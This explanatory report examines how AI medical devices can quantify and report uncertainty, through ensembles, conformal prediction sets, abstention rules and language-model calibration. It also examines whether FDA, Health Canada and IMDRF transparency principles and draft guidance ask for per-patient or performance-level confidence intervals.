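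An ordinary probability does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so developers estimate epistemic uncertainty by checking how much the prediction would change if the model had been trained differently. Kompa and colleagues resampled a public heart disease dataset 1,000 times, trained a simple model on each resample, and compared the predictions for two patients. One patient's predicted risk was 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the models, and the other's was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. They suggest that a doctor might want more information about the second patient before deciding.

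Three methods apply the same idea to neural networks:

- **Ensembles.** Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. They average the predictions and treat disagreement between the networks as epistemic uncertainty.
- **Bayesian methods.** Developers treat the network's internal weights, w, as uncertain. They start with a range of plausible weights and use the training data, D, to work out how probable each setting is. The prediction for a patient x is then an average over all of them: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it.
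- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Developers randomly switch off some of the network's units, make a prediction, and repeat this many times. The spread of the predictions is the estimate. Under certain assumptions this approximates a Bayesian method, and it needs only one trained network.

Developers who have several predictions for one patient can use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For a yes-or-no question, entropy runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 50 percent. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the epistemic part. If five networks all give 50 percent, the total uncertainty and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. If they give 10, 10, 50, 90 and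 90 percent, the average prediction is also 50 percent, so the total is again 1 bit. But the average entropy is 0.58 bits, so the epistemic part, which comes from the networks' disagreement, is 0.42 bits.

The methods differ in quality and in how much computation they need. Bhatt and colleagues rate ensembles among the best performers, partly because they stay better calibrated when the data change, but a manufacturer has to train and run every network in the ensemble. Kompa and colleagues warn that variational inference, a popular Bayesian approximation, tends to underestimate uncertainty, and that it worked well only on simple datasets in a large comparison. Lechuga López and colleagues found all three methods in medical research. They also describe studies of eye images and prostate cancer that use a newer method, evidential deep learning, in which a single network estimates both the answer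 and the strength of the evidence for it. They conclude that use in actual healthcare remains limited.

A small spread does not prove that the answer is right. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, for instance if every training image of a disease came from one type of scanner. The spread also has no fixed meaning for a user until the manufacturer has compared it with real errors. For example, a standard deviation of 7.6 points does not guarantee that the true risk lies within any particular range.

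### Prediction sets

A prediction set does come with a promise. Instead of one diagnosis, the device gives a list that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. The usual method is **split conformal prediction**, which works with almost any model. Suppose a manufacturer wants lists that contain the true diagnosis 90 percent of the time for a model that classifies skin lesions:

1. It sets aside 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom it did not use for training. These are the calibration cases.
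2. It runs the model on each of them and calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the cut-off. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounded up if necessary, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this is 0.80.
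4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.80. In other words, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 percent.

If the model gives a new patient a 55 percent chance of melanoma, 30 percent of a harmless mole and 15 percent of something else, the device lists melanoma and a harmless mole.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are put in order. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists.

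*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) shows how large prediction sets can get. The study tested two small language models on medical exam questions. With a 90 percent target, the sets contained the right answer almost exactly 90 percent of the time in every test. But on average, the better model's sets included 63 percent of the options in English, and the weaker model's included 89 percent in Arabic. Choosing 90 percent of the options at random would also have included the right answer 90 percent of the time.

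The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 200 have rare ones. If the lists include the correct condition for 95 percent of the common cases and 70 percent of the rare ones, the overall rate is 90 percent, as the manufacturer promised. A patient with a rare condition still has a 30 percent chance of getting a list that omits it. Kompa and colleagues compare this to giving someone the average survival rate for a cancer instead of a rate based on that person's own features. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual without further assumptions. But a manufacturer can calibrate separately for groups it defines in advance, if it has enough cases in each.

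The 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. A manufacturer that calibrates its device once, with 99 patients, may get a long-run rate from roughly 83 to 95 percent. More calibration cases would bring it closer to 90.

The guarantee may not hold when the population changes. If a new hospital has different scanners or sicker patients, the new scores are no longer equally likely to fall in each position. If they are higher on average, the lists will miss the true diagnosis more often than stated. Kompa and colleagues mention an extension for when the mix of patients changes but the link between their features and the disease stays the same. Otherwise, the hospital needs to repeat the calibration with its own patients.

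### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A classifier normally outputs one of a fixed set of answers defined by its developers. A model that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia will also give a knee X-ray one of those two labels, and may do so with high stated confidence. A separate check can detect unfamiliar inputs by testing whether a case resembles the training data.

Developers can measure the distance between a new case and the training cases, or use disagreement among the models in an ensemble, which tends to grow where data are sparse. Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model, have such a check built in because their predictions become less certain as a new case becomes less similar to the training cases. However, they are hard to use with large datasets. The manufacturer has to choose the threshold for an alarm and should test it on the kinds of odd input that hospitals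 produce, such as blurred scans, children's scans or images with metal implants. An alarm does not mean that the result is wrong, and the model can still be wrong about a case that looks familiar.

The device can then warn the user or refuse to answer. Kompa and colleagues describe a rule for **abstention** that assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong one, and α, a value between 0 and 1, to an abstention. The expected penalty for answering is the probability of being wrong, so the device should abstain whenever that probability is greater than α. If α is 0.05, the device answers only when its answer is at least 95 percent likely to be correct. In another approach, the manufacturer chooses an acceptable error rate and adjusts the threshold until the device meets it on test data.

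Both approaches depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Bhatt and colleagues explain that an underconfident device refers too many cases to a busy doctor, while an overconfident one leads people to act on unreliable results.

Abstention also makes accuracy figures harder to compare. In Mariya's study, the better model got 43.9 percent of the English questions wrong. When it answered only the 20 percent of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate was 9.8 percent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the second figure, but a hospital would also need to know that the device left four out of five questions for someone else to answer. If the device abstains mostly in one group of patients, that group also benefits less from it.

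### Free-text answers

A language model that writes a report or answers a question in its own words has no fixed list of diagnoses to attach probabilities to. It calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) instead. But different wordings can have the same meaning, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor guide to whether its content is right.

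One alternative is **sampled agreement**. The developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers are pneumonia, two are heart failure and one is a blood clot, agreement on pneumonia is 70 percent. This is repeatability applied to text. The developer can also reword the question to test reproducibility.

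*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) ran several models three times on 50 radiology cases and measured each model's agreement with itself by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.53 and Claude Opus 4.1 about zero. These figures are rough because there were only 50 cases, but a single answer from Claude Opus 4.1 would have given a hospital little idea of what the model would answer for the same case the next time.

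Rewording seems to matter less, at least in one small test. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) compared answers to 15 questions about bird flu. GPT-5's answers were slightly more alike across different wordings than across repeats of one wording, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference. Agreement between answers can't reveal an error the model makes every time, and 70 percent agreement does not mean a 70 percent chance of being right unless someone has checked agreement against correct answers.

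Another method is **stated confidence**, where the developer asks the model how sure it is. The number is easy to get and read, but the model generates it like any other text, so it also needs checking. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had each state its confidence. GPT-5, the only one with fairly good calibration, answered 82 to 84 percent correctly and was slightly underconfident.

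The researchers also added warnings to the questions, for instance that some clinical details might be incomplete, and found that the models' confidence did not fall as they thought it should. This is weak evidence of a fault, because the warnings did not change the questions themselves and accuracy stayed about the same. Their other test, which replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", gives stronger evidence. Some models still chose a wrong answer with high confidence, which in a clinic would mean naming a disease when they should have abstained.

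With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also read the probability of each option directly from the model. Mariya did this with the two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, and found them badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.49. Qwen was more than 99 percent confident on 69 percent of the English questions, but answered only about two-thirds of those correctly.

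A simple correction, **temperature scaling**, removed most of the error, lowering the ECE to between 0.04 and 0.07. It divides the model's internal scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses that number to fit a set of questions with known answers. But the correction made Jais resemble device A in the earlier example, since most of its probabilities ended up close to the rate of correct answers expected from guessing. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only about 0.6 in English and slightly lower in Arabic.

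A model that is well calibrated overall can also be poorly calibrated for particular patients. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on cases with signs of Alzheimer's disease, depression or both. In most conditions the model was always right but its confidence averaged 75 to 85 percent, so it was underconfident. In one condition with conflicting signs, its confidence averaged 73 percent but only 44 percent of its answers were correct. A model could plausibly fail on such cases, because doctors find them hard too. But the 44 percent is only four correct answers out of nine, with a Wilson interval of 19 to 73 percent. The result justifies testing more cases of this kind but does not yet establish overconfidence.

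These studies suggest that newer and larger models are better calibrated, but they tested different models on different questions. Exam questions are also more clear-cut than real patients' cases, and developers have since released newer models. A manufacturer would have to measure calibration again for its own model and task, and after every update.

### What data each kind needs

A manufacturer can calculate a confidence interval from the test results it already has. Measuring repeatability usually requires a new study, because few patients have two scans close together. Most of the other methods need data that the manufacturer did not use for training, from patients who have known diagnoses and resemble those the device will be used on.

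| Kind | Question it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance uncertainty | How precisely do we know the device's accuracy across patients? | Test results, with enough relevant patients in each group |
| Repeatability | How much would the result change if we measured again in the same way? | Two or more measurements per patient, close together |
| Reproducibility | How much would it change with another scanner, operator or site? | Measurements under each of those conditions |
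| Calibrated probability | How likely is it that this patient has the disease? | Stated probabilities and true outcomes for many patients |
| Prediction interval | What range should contain this patient's true value? | Predicted and true values for many patients |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Has the model learned enough about patients like this one? | Training data and several versions of the model; true outcomes to check the estimate |
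| Prediction set | Which diagnoses should we keep in mind? | Calibration cases from the same population as future patients |
| Unfamiliar-input check | Does this case resemble the training data? | Training data and realistic examples of unusual inputs |
| Abstention | Should a person decide this case instead? | An uncertainty estimate, true outcomes and a judgement about the cost of errors |
| Sampled agreement | Would the model give the same answer again? | Repeated answers to each question; correct answers to check their meaning |
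| Stated confidence | How sure does the model claim to be? | The model's own figure; correct answers to check it |

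## Do the principles ask for uncertainty about each patient's result?

In the transparency principles, the regulators give five examples of limitations that are good practice to communicate. One is "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs". This is the closest they come to mentioning uncertainty, a word they never use. On the *performance reading* of this phrase, a manufacturer publishes an interval around the device's measured accuracy, such as a sensitivity of 90 percent with an interval from 83 to 94 percent. On the *per-patient reading*, which is also possible, the device shows an interval with every result, such as an artery width of 43 mm with a range of 41 to 45 mm. A manufacturer would need only a few lines in the manual to satisfy the performance reading, but might have to build and test a new feature to satisfy the per-patient reading.

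### What the phrase most likely means

The word "outputs" supports the per-patient reading. Elsewhere in the FDA's copy of the principles, an output is what the device produces when someone uses it. The regulators discuss an output's basis, its effect on care, and features of it that might trigger a warning. They use "performance" when they mean accuracy, including two items later in the same list.

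The term "confidence interval", however, suggests uncertainty about a device's overall performance. In strict usage, it applies to a quantity such as the device's sensitivity, and the range for one patient's value is called a prediction interval. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* follows this usage in its proposed minimum reporting standards, which recommend 95 percent confidence intervals for performance measures and conformal prediction for individual results. Tolias (2019), in *Explainable AI in Medicine, Confidence Intervals and Warnings*, uses the term more loosely for an algorithm's certainty about one specific prediction, and writes of a "low" confidence interval, as if it were a score. The regulators were writing for a broad audience and may have used the term just as loosely.

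The regulators' other documents are better evidence of what they meant. Health Canada's *Draft guidance* on MLMDs, which refers readers to the transparency principles, asks for labelling to include "the performance uncertainty (for example, confidence intervals)". A separate item covers information that helps users interpret each output, and its examples are confidence scores and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. The FDA's binding order on heart-imaging software also uses "confidence intervals" for performance test results. Two of the three regulators therefore apply "confidence intervals" to performance in their own documents. Health Canada also asks for an "estimate of the uncertainty of the outputs", but as part of the test evidence in a licence application, and that wording is about as ambiguous as the original phrase.

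The position of the phrase gives weaker clues. The other four examples of limitations are facts about the device as a whole, which a manufacturer could write down before selling it. In the summary table, the regulators list only "confidence intervals" under "device limitations", without mentioning outputs. That makes the item look even more like a property of the device, though they may have left outputs out just to keep the table short. However, if the regulators meant intervals around accuracy, it is slightly odd that they didn't mention them in their sentence on performance.

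Yes/no devices are a bigger problem for the per-patient reading. Triage software that flags a scan gives no number to put a range around, so on this reading the example would not apply to such devices unless the manufacturer changed them to show a probability. The performance reading works for any device with test results. This doesn't settle which reading is right, because the regulators introduce the list with "can include" and don't expect every example to suit every device.

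An intermediate reading is also possible. Suppose the software flagged 200 patients' scans in a test, and 120 of those patients had the disease. The manufacturer could tell users that 60 percent of flags are correct, with a Wilson interval of about 53 to 67 percent. That interval is "associated with" a particular output, but it still describes uncertainty about the software's performance, because every flagged patient gets the same range.

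The performance reading is more likely, mainly because of how Health Canada and the FDA use the term elsewhere. But the wording is loose enough that a manufacturer following either reading could fairly claim to have followed the principles.

### Do the principles imply it anyway?

Someone who accepts the performance reading can still argue for per-patient uncertainty from the principles' general aims:

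1. Manufacturers should communicate information that could affect risks and patient outcomes.
2. How uncertain a device's result is for a particular patient is information of that kind.
3. Manufacturers should therefore communicate it.

The first premise closely follows the regulators' own account of effective transparency. Health Canada (2023) had already used nearly the same words to define transparency in an earlier draft. But the regulators describe good transparency here without saying what a manufacturer should do. A company that leaves out such information has been less transparent, but the principles attach no consequence to that.

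For the second premise, Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, offer a worked example with invented figures. An AI tool assesses a patient with chest discomfort. It gives a 52 percent probability to acid reflux and 18 percent to muscle pain, both of which carry a 0.1 percent risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. It gives the other 30 percent to three dangerous conditions: acute coronary syndrome (18 percent, with a 15 percent risk), a blood clot in the lung (8 percent, with a 10 percent risk) and a tear in the aorta (4 percent, with a 50 percent risk). The patient's overall risk is the average of these risks, weighted by the probability of each condition. Reflux and muscle pain carry the same risk, so they can share one term with a combined probability of 70 percent:

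(0.70 × 0.1%) + (0.18 × 15%) + (0.08 × 10%) + (0.04 × 50%) = 5.57%

If the tool reports only "reflux", a doctor or hospital software may use the 0.1 percent risk for people who really have reflux. If the tool's probabilities are right and the risk within each condition is the same for this patient as for others, the actual risk is about 5.6 percent, more than 50 times higher. That difference could determine whether the doctor sends the patient home or orders a scan.

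The missing information doesn't always matter. Humpherys and Jones show that the risk based on the most likely label can differ from the weighted risk by at most

B = (1 − probability of the most likely label) × (largest gap between its risk and any other label's risk)

If the label's risk is more than B away from the risk at which a doctor would act, the label's risk and the weighted risk lead to the same decision. Suppose a radiologist would call a breast lesion either "probably benign", with a 1 percent risk of cancer, or mildly suspicious, with a 6 percent risk, and doctors act at 2 percent. If the model is 90 percent sure of "probably benign", B is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points. The label's risk is 1 point below the threshold, so knowing how sure the model is can't change the decision. If the model is only 70 percent sure, B is 1.5 points and the weighted risk is 2.5 percent, so the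 decision changes.

The second premise is therefore true for some patients and false for others, and the proportion depends on the device. A manufacturer could measure this proportion by making both calculations for a sample of past patients and counting how often the decisions differ. It would need to know what happened to those patients only to tell which decision was better.

In its April 2026 draft, the IMDRF names "lack of explanation on probability of error" as a risk of AI-enabled devices and describes transparency as a way to address such risks. It doesn't specify whether this means the probability of error for one patient or for the device in general. Its list of labelling elements includes measured performance, performance in subgroups and how to interpret the output, but not the uncertainty of an individual result.

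### Objections and replies

Because the principles are voluntary, they can imply at most a recommendation to report uncertainty about each patient's result, not a requirement. Most of what the regulators say in them is also no stronger than a recommendation.

Another objection is that the regulators ask only for "appropriate" information, which varies with the device and its users. The principles therefore can't support a general rule that every device should report uncertainty for each patient. But asking for appropriate information strengthens the case for reporting it on some devices, such as one whose errors can cause serious harm and whose users have time to order another test. In an emergency, it may weigh against reporting it. The IMDRF warns that having to interpret complex outputs without clarifying information may impede decisions, and it lists information overload as a risk.

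The regulators evidently did not mean their definition of transparency to exclude facts about a single result, such as its uncertainty. A critic could object that the definition covers information "about" a device, while the uncertainty of one person's result seems to be about that person. But the definition also includes logic, which can concern a single output.

The main objection to reading the principles as asking for uncertainty about each patient's result is that a manufacturer can disclose what it knows without producing a new estimate. The regulators limit three of their five examples of limitations to what is "known", and they ask for the device's logic only when it is available. A manufacturer that has never estimated the uncertainty of individual results has no such estimate to disclose.

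Many manufacturers, however, already have a relevant number. A typical classifier calculates a probability for each possible answer before it displays the most likely one. Humpherys and Jones call replacing the probabilities with a single label "hardening". A manufacturer that does this discards information, although the raw probabilities may be badly calibrated and need correction before anyone can rely on them. The regulators also don't write "known" or "when available" next to confidence intervals. Manufacturers have to calculate those on either reading, so the regulators must have expected them to do more than pass on existing facts.

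American product liability law offers a comparison. Tolias quotes a California Supreme Court ruling that, under strict liability, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were "known or knowable" given the best scientific knowledge of the time. Similarly, according to a widely used summary of US tort law, a seller is expected to carry out reasonable testing before sale and discover the risks it would reveal. Under that standard, a manufacturer can't excuse a missing warning by saying that it never tested for the risk. Tolias suggests that a warning for medical AI might "in certain instances" have to include the algorithm's certainty about the specific prediction, especially in rare and complex cases.

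The comparison has limits. These rules decide who pays after an injury, and courts did not develop them for machine learning. Tolias does not say how much research they would require from a manufacturer, and warns that a stated certainty can itself give a false sense of high performance. The regulators also did not use the word "knowable" in the principles.

Three other passages show that the regulators want people to judge individual results. They say that understanding a model's logic helps people judge an output critically, and that knowing how developers built a device can help people assess whether an output is justifiable. They also suggest warnings triggered by features of the input or output. An alert for results with high uncertainty would serve all these purposes.

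But none of the passages is about uncertainty. An explanation of the logic behind a score shows a doctor which measurements raised it, but not how far off it may be. The regulators say only that triggered warnings "may be appropriate", and such a warning could be about a missing blood test, with no estimate of uncertainty.

If a manufacturer has a reliable estimate of per-patient uncertainty that could change a patient's care, withholding it is therefore hard to reconcile with the principles. The case for asking a manufacturer without an estimate to develop one is much weaker. But the regulators call it good practice to communicate "gaps in information", so such a manufacturer could at least tell users that the device does not indicate how certain each result is.

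### The two readings applied to three devices

| Device | Performance reading | Per-patient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no scan flag | Sensitivity and specificity, each with an interval | No interval possible; the nearest substitute is a probability |
| Ejection fraction | Average error, with an interval | A range around this patient's value |
| Risk score | Accuracy and calibration, with intervals | A range around this patient's risk |

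Suppose triage software calculates a probability of bleeding in the brain and flags every scan above 50 percent. Scans at 48 percent and 2 percent both go unflagged, and the radiologist sees no difference between them. The radiologist could tell these two patients apart if the software showed the probability, but not from intervals around sensitivity and specificity, which would instead help the hospital decide whether to buy the software. The regulators mention intervals and not probabilities, so the phrase gives the least support to per-patient reporting for this device, even though the software already calculates a probability for each patient.

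When a device chooses between more than two answers, the probability of the top answer may not be enough. In another invented example from Humpherys and Jones, a model gives two patients the same leading diagnosis with 70 percent probability. The remaining 30 percent goes to a condition with a 2 percent risk of a bad outcome for one patient, and to a condition with a 90 percent risk for the other. The patients' overall risks are 1.3 and 27.7 percent.

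**An ejection fraction.** Here both readings produce an interval in the same units, and a user could easily confuse them. Suppose a manufacturer tests its software on 400 patients, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average error is

± 1.96 × 6 ÷ √400 = ± 0.6 points

If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, the range for a single patient is

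± 1.96 × 6 = ± 12 points

A patient with a measured ejection fraction of 42 percent could then have a true value anywhere from about 30 to 54 percent. That range includes 40 percent, the usual upper limit for diagnosing heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. Testing 1,600 patients would halve the performance interval from ±0.6 to ±0.3 points, but the interval for an individual patient would stay at about ±12. If software followed the performance reading but displayed that interval beside a patient's result, as "42 percent ± 0.6", a doctor would think the measurement was about 20 times more precise than it is.

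The example also weakens the objection about new estimates, because the manufacturer can calculate the 12-point range from test results it already has. Calculating a range that is wider for unclear scans takes more work, but suitable methods exist. Lechuga López and colleagues cite a study that used ensembles to estimate ejection fraction from video frames. The FDA's binding rule for this type of software covers only the performance reading.

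A calibrated risk score of 20 percent already expresses uncertainty about whether the patient will fall ill. An interval of, say, 10 to 35 percent would also show how precisely the model has estimated that risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* criticises most such models for giving only a single figure. Developers often train them on too few patients, which makes individual predictions unstable. The paper recommends that risk calculators also display the uncertainty of their estimates, but it says that communicating this uncertainty to patients is difficult and "should not always be done".

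An interval around a patient's predicted risk is less clearly useful for decisions than one around the measurement. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is above 10 percent and has to choose now, two patients with a 20 percent risk get the same treatment, however wide their intervals. The interval is useful when the doctor can wait, order another test or give more weight to other findings. For a score that isn't a probability, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a range would mean little until users knew what risk each score represented.

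A hospital would also need to know which population the risk applies to. In the breast-imaging example, Humpherys and Jones move the model from a population where 10 percent of lesions are suspicious to a clinic where 40 percent are. For the same image, the correct risk rises from 2.5 to 4.6 percent. An interval that reflected only the size of the training data would not show this change.

### How commentators read the principles

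In their survey, Lechuga López and colleagues remark that healthcare AI regulations rarely mention uncertainty quantification explicitly. That is fair to the transparency principles if "explicitly" means using the term, but the regulators do recommend one form of uncertainty quantification on either reading of the confidence-interval phrase. The survey is correct on its wider point that the regulators set no expectations for calibration, for detecting unfamiliar inputs or for referring uncertain cases to a person.

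Humpherys and Jones come closer to saying that the principles imply something more. They cite the principles and four other regulatory documents as guidance that "already points in this direction", meaning towards checking whether a device's displayed result preserves the patient's risk. They do not say that this check is required, and they describe their own proposals as "not FDA requirements".

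Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) take a partly contrary view in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*. They argue that existing law and regulations already require medical machine learning to be reliable, transparent and explainable, though often "to an uncertain degree". A regulator could base a duty to report uncertainty on these requirements. But the paper predates the transparency principles by two years, and it treats uncertainty quantification as a technical challenge rather than a property the law requires.

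*Artificial intelligence in oncology* makes a stronger claim about a European law, stating that Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act mandate uncertainty quantification. Those articles cover information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but they do not use the term "uncertainty quantification". The paper's claim is therefore an inference, like the argument from the principles' general aims, but it is drawn from binding law.

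## What do the regulators' own documents ask for?

The FDA has written more about uncertainty than Health Canada or the MHRA, though mainly in guidance that is still in draft. The FDA and Health Canada want users to see confidence intervals for a device's performance, but they ask about the uncertainty of its outputs mostly to inform their own reviewers. The MHRA is still developing new rules for software and AI.

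### The FDA's draft guidance

On 7 January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance on what manufacturers should include in an application to sell an AI-enabled device. It covers 510(k) notifications, De Novo requests and premarket approval, and the FDA presents it as a continuation of its work on the GMLP and transparency principles. Every page is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". Even in final guidance, the FDA uses "should" for what it recommends but does not require.

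The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA had made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in that period. These plans can slip, since one of the seven documents the agency hopes to finalise is left over from the previous year's list.

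The FDA raises uncertainty in the draft's advice on labelling, data, model development, testing and public summaries, and means something slightly different by it in each place. The draft has no separate section on uncertainty.

### Intervals around measured performance

The FDA makes the clearest request in its advice on labelling, where it writes that "all performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals". This is much firmer than the transparency principles, which list confidence intervals as one example of what a description of limitations "can include". The request plainly concerns performance uncertainty, since the FDA's examples of performance measures include sensitivity, specificity and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct.

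The FDA also wants labelling to explain how performance varies between important subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race, disease severity, hospital or equipment. A manufacturer that makes no specific claim about a subgroup should try to include "reasonable numbers" of its members, but does not need enough for a statistically conclusive result. Many subgroup confidence intervals will therefore be wide, and users will need to see them to know how uncertain the results are.

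In the application, the interval helps decide whether a device passes its main test. The manufacturer sets a performance goal before the study and can then compare the lower end of a 95 percent two-sided interval with that goal. The FDA says conclusions based on the single best estimate are generally not acceptable in the main analysis, because they ignore sampling error.

The agency illustrates this with invented software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The goals are for the lower limit of the confidence interval to be at least 75 percent for sensitivity and at least 50 percent for positive predictive value. In a test on 25,000 patients, the software flags 4,200 of the 5,000 who have the disease. Its sensitivity is 84 percent, with an interval from 82.9 to 85 percent, so it meets the sensitivity goal. If the company had tested only 50 patients with the disease and the software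 had flagged 42, the sensitivity would still be 84 percent, but the Wilson interval would run from about 71 to 92 percent and the software would miss the goal.

A company can make an interval look narrower than it should be by counting several measurements from one patient as if they came from different people. Two X-rays of the same person tend to be easy or hard for the same reasons, so the second adds less information than an X-ray of someone new. Statisticians often express this as an effective sample size:

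effective number = total measurements ÷ [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

Here m is the number of measurements per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. Suppose a company tests 1,000 images, ten from each of 100 patients, and ρ is 0.5. The images then give about as much information as 182 independent ones. If the device's sensitivity is 90 percent, a calculation that ignores the correlation gives an interval of about ±1.9 percentage points, when it should be about ±4.4. The FDA asks manufacturers to account for such correlations and suggests the bootstrap or formulas designed for clustered data. The bootstrap works here only if the manufacturer resamples whole patients rather than single images.

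The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. When clinicians supply the reference standard, the manufacturer should assess how often they disagree with one another or with their own earlier readings. A confidence interval does not account for their errors. If the clinicians are wrong about 5 percent of patients, a perfect device would appear only 95 percent accurate, and testing more patients would narrow the interval around that wrong figure.

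### Uncertainty in the device's outputs

The FDA calls information on "the uncertainty of device outputs" important because it "helps reviewers understand how to interpret device outputs", but doesn't ask for this information in labelling. It suggests repeatability and reproducibility studies to measure this uncertainty when no law or other guidance specifies them for a type of device. In its list of study results, it asks for these evaluations only "when feasible, and appropriate".

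In what the FDA calls a precision study, researchers measure the same patient repeatedly, with the same or different operators and devices. They report a standard deviation for each patient, or a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Researchers don't need to know the patient's true condition, so such a study can be a cheap way to find problems before a larger clinical trial.

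A precision study can also be useful for a device that only answers yes or no. The FDA suggests analysing a continuous value, such as the model's probability score. Suppose software flags everyone with a score above 0.50, and one patient's score averages 0.48 over many recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the recordings will produce a flag. Another patient, who averages 0.20 with the same standard deviation, will almost never be flagged. The coefficient of variation would be misleading here, because it is about 10 percent for the first patient and 25 percent for the second, even though the second patient's yes-or-no result is far more stable.

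The FDA accepts that some devices can't be studied with repeated measurements. Repeated X-rays would expose patients to unnecessary radiation, and a monitor that tracks changing blood pressure never measures the same value twice. For devices that run on ordinary smartphones, the FDA says small changes in lighting, camera angle or image noise may affect the result.

Precision studies do not show whether a stable output is correct. Prediction intervals or prediction sets would address that problem more directly, but the FDA does not suggest them.

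In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain any calibration of the model's output when they describe how they developed the model. It says that prognostic devices, which predict the course of a disease, may need a calibration analysis, and it lists a calibration plot as one way to evaluate devices that give a continuous risk score. A manufacturer that submits a risk calculator without evidence of calibration could therefore expect questions from a reviewer. But the FDA sets no standard for good calibration and doesn't include calibration in its list of what users should learn from the labelling. Elsewhere in the draft, it uses "calibration" to mean adjustments that users make to keep a device working properly, which have nothing to do with probabilities.

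The most ambiguous request concerns the public summary that the FDA publishes after authorising most devices. The agency wants the summary to include "a description of the statistical confidence level of predictions", with any other measures of confidence and uncertainty "as applicable". "Predictions" suggests results for individual patients, but "statistical confidence level" normally means the 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval. The FDA's own sample summary for Disease X gives statistical uncertainty only as intervals around performance figures, so a manufacturer that copied it would report nothing about individual predictions.

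### The model card

The FDA suggests that manufacturers summarise their devices in a **model card**, a short, structured description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The card is optional, and the FDA says its example card is not a template. But the example's wording may help explain what the regulators meant by "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs" in the transparency principles.

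The FDA reuses the principles' list of five limitations in the card, in the same order and much the same wording. The main change is to the second item, which now reads "Precision (reproducibility) associated with the provided outputs". The FDA moved confidence intervals to the line above the list, where they apply to accuracy measures such as sensitivity.

When the FDA rewrote the item seven months later, it treated uncertainty "associated with" outputs as separate from uncertainty about accuracy. This counts somewhat against the performance reading of the principles. The FDA may have been clarifying what the regulators had always meant, or correcting a phrase it now considered a mistake. Neither explanation fully supports the per-patient reading, because a manufacturer could satisfy the new wording with one figure for typical variation between measurements. The manufacturer would still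 need to run a precision study, which the performance reading does not require.

In the completed card for Disease X, the FDA omits the precision item. The software gives one of three messages: that the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, that the disease is unlikely, or that the recording failed a quality check. The last message is a simple form of abstention. The software does not show a probability, although the FDA elsewhere describes its output as "the likelihood of whether a patient has Disease X".

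A doctor who gets a positive result can still use the PPV of 55.3 percent, with an interval from 54.1 to 56.4, to help judge how reliable the result is. The FDA recommends explaining such figures in plain language. In its example, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the software would correctly flag 168 patients and wrongly flag 136. These counts are probably easier for most readers to use than a table of percentages, but they assume that 20 percent of patients have the disease. In a clinic where 5 percent have it, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 42 out of 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 162. The PPV would fall to about 21 percent, far outside the published interval.

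Another weakness of the sample is that it gives sensitivity for each racial group but has only placeholders for the confidence intervals, with a note that real manufacturers should fill them in. The smallest group also has only about 75 people, or 0.3 percent of the test patients. If a fifth of them had the disease, the group's sensitivity of 83.6 percent would be based on about 15 patients, and the Wilson interval would run from roughly 59 to 95 percent.

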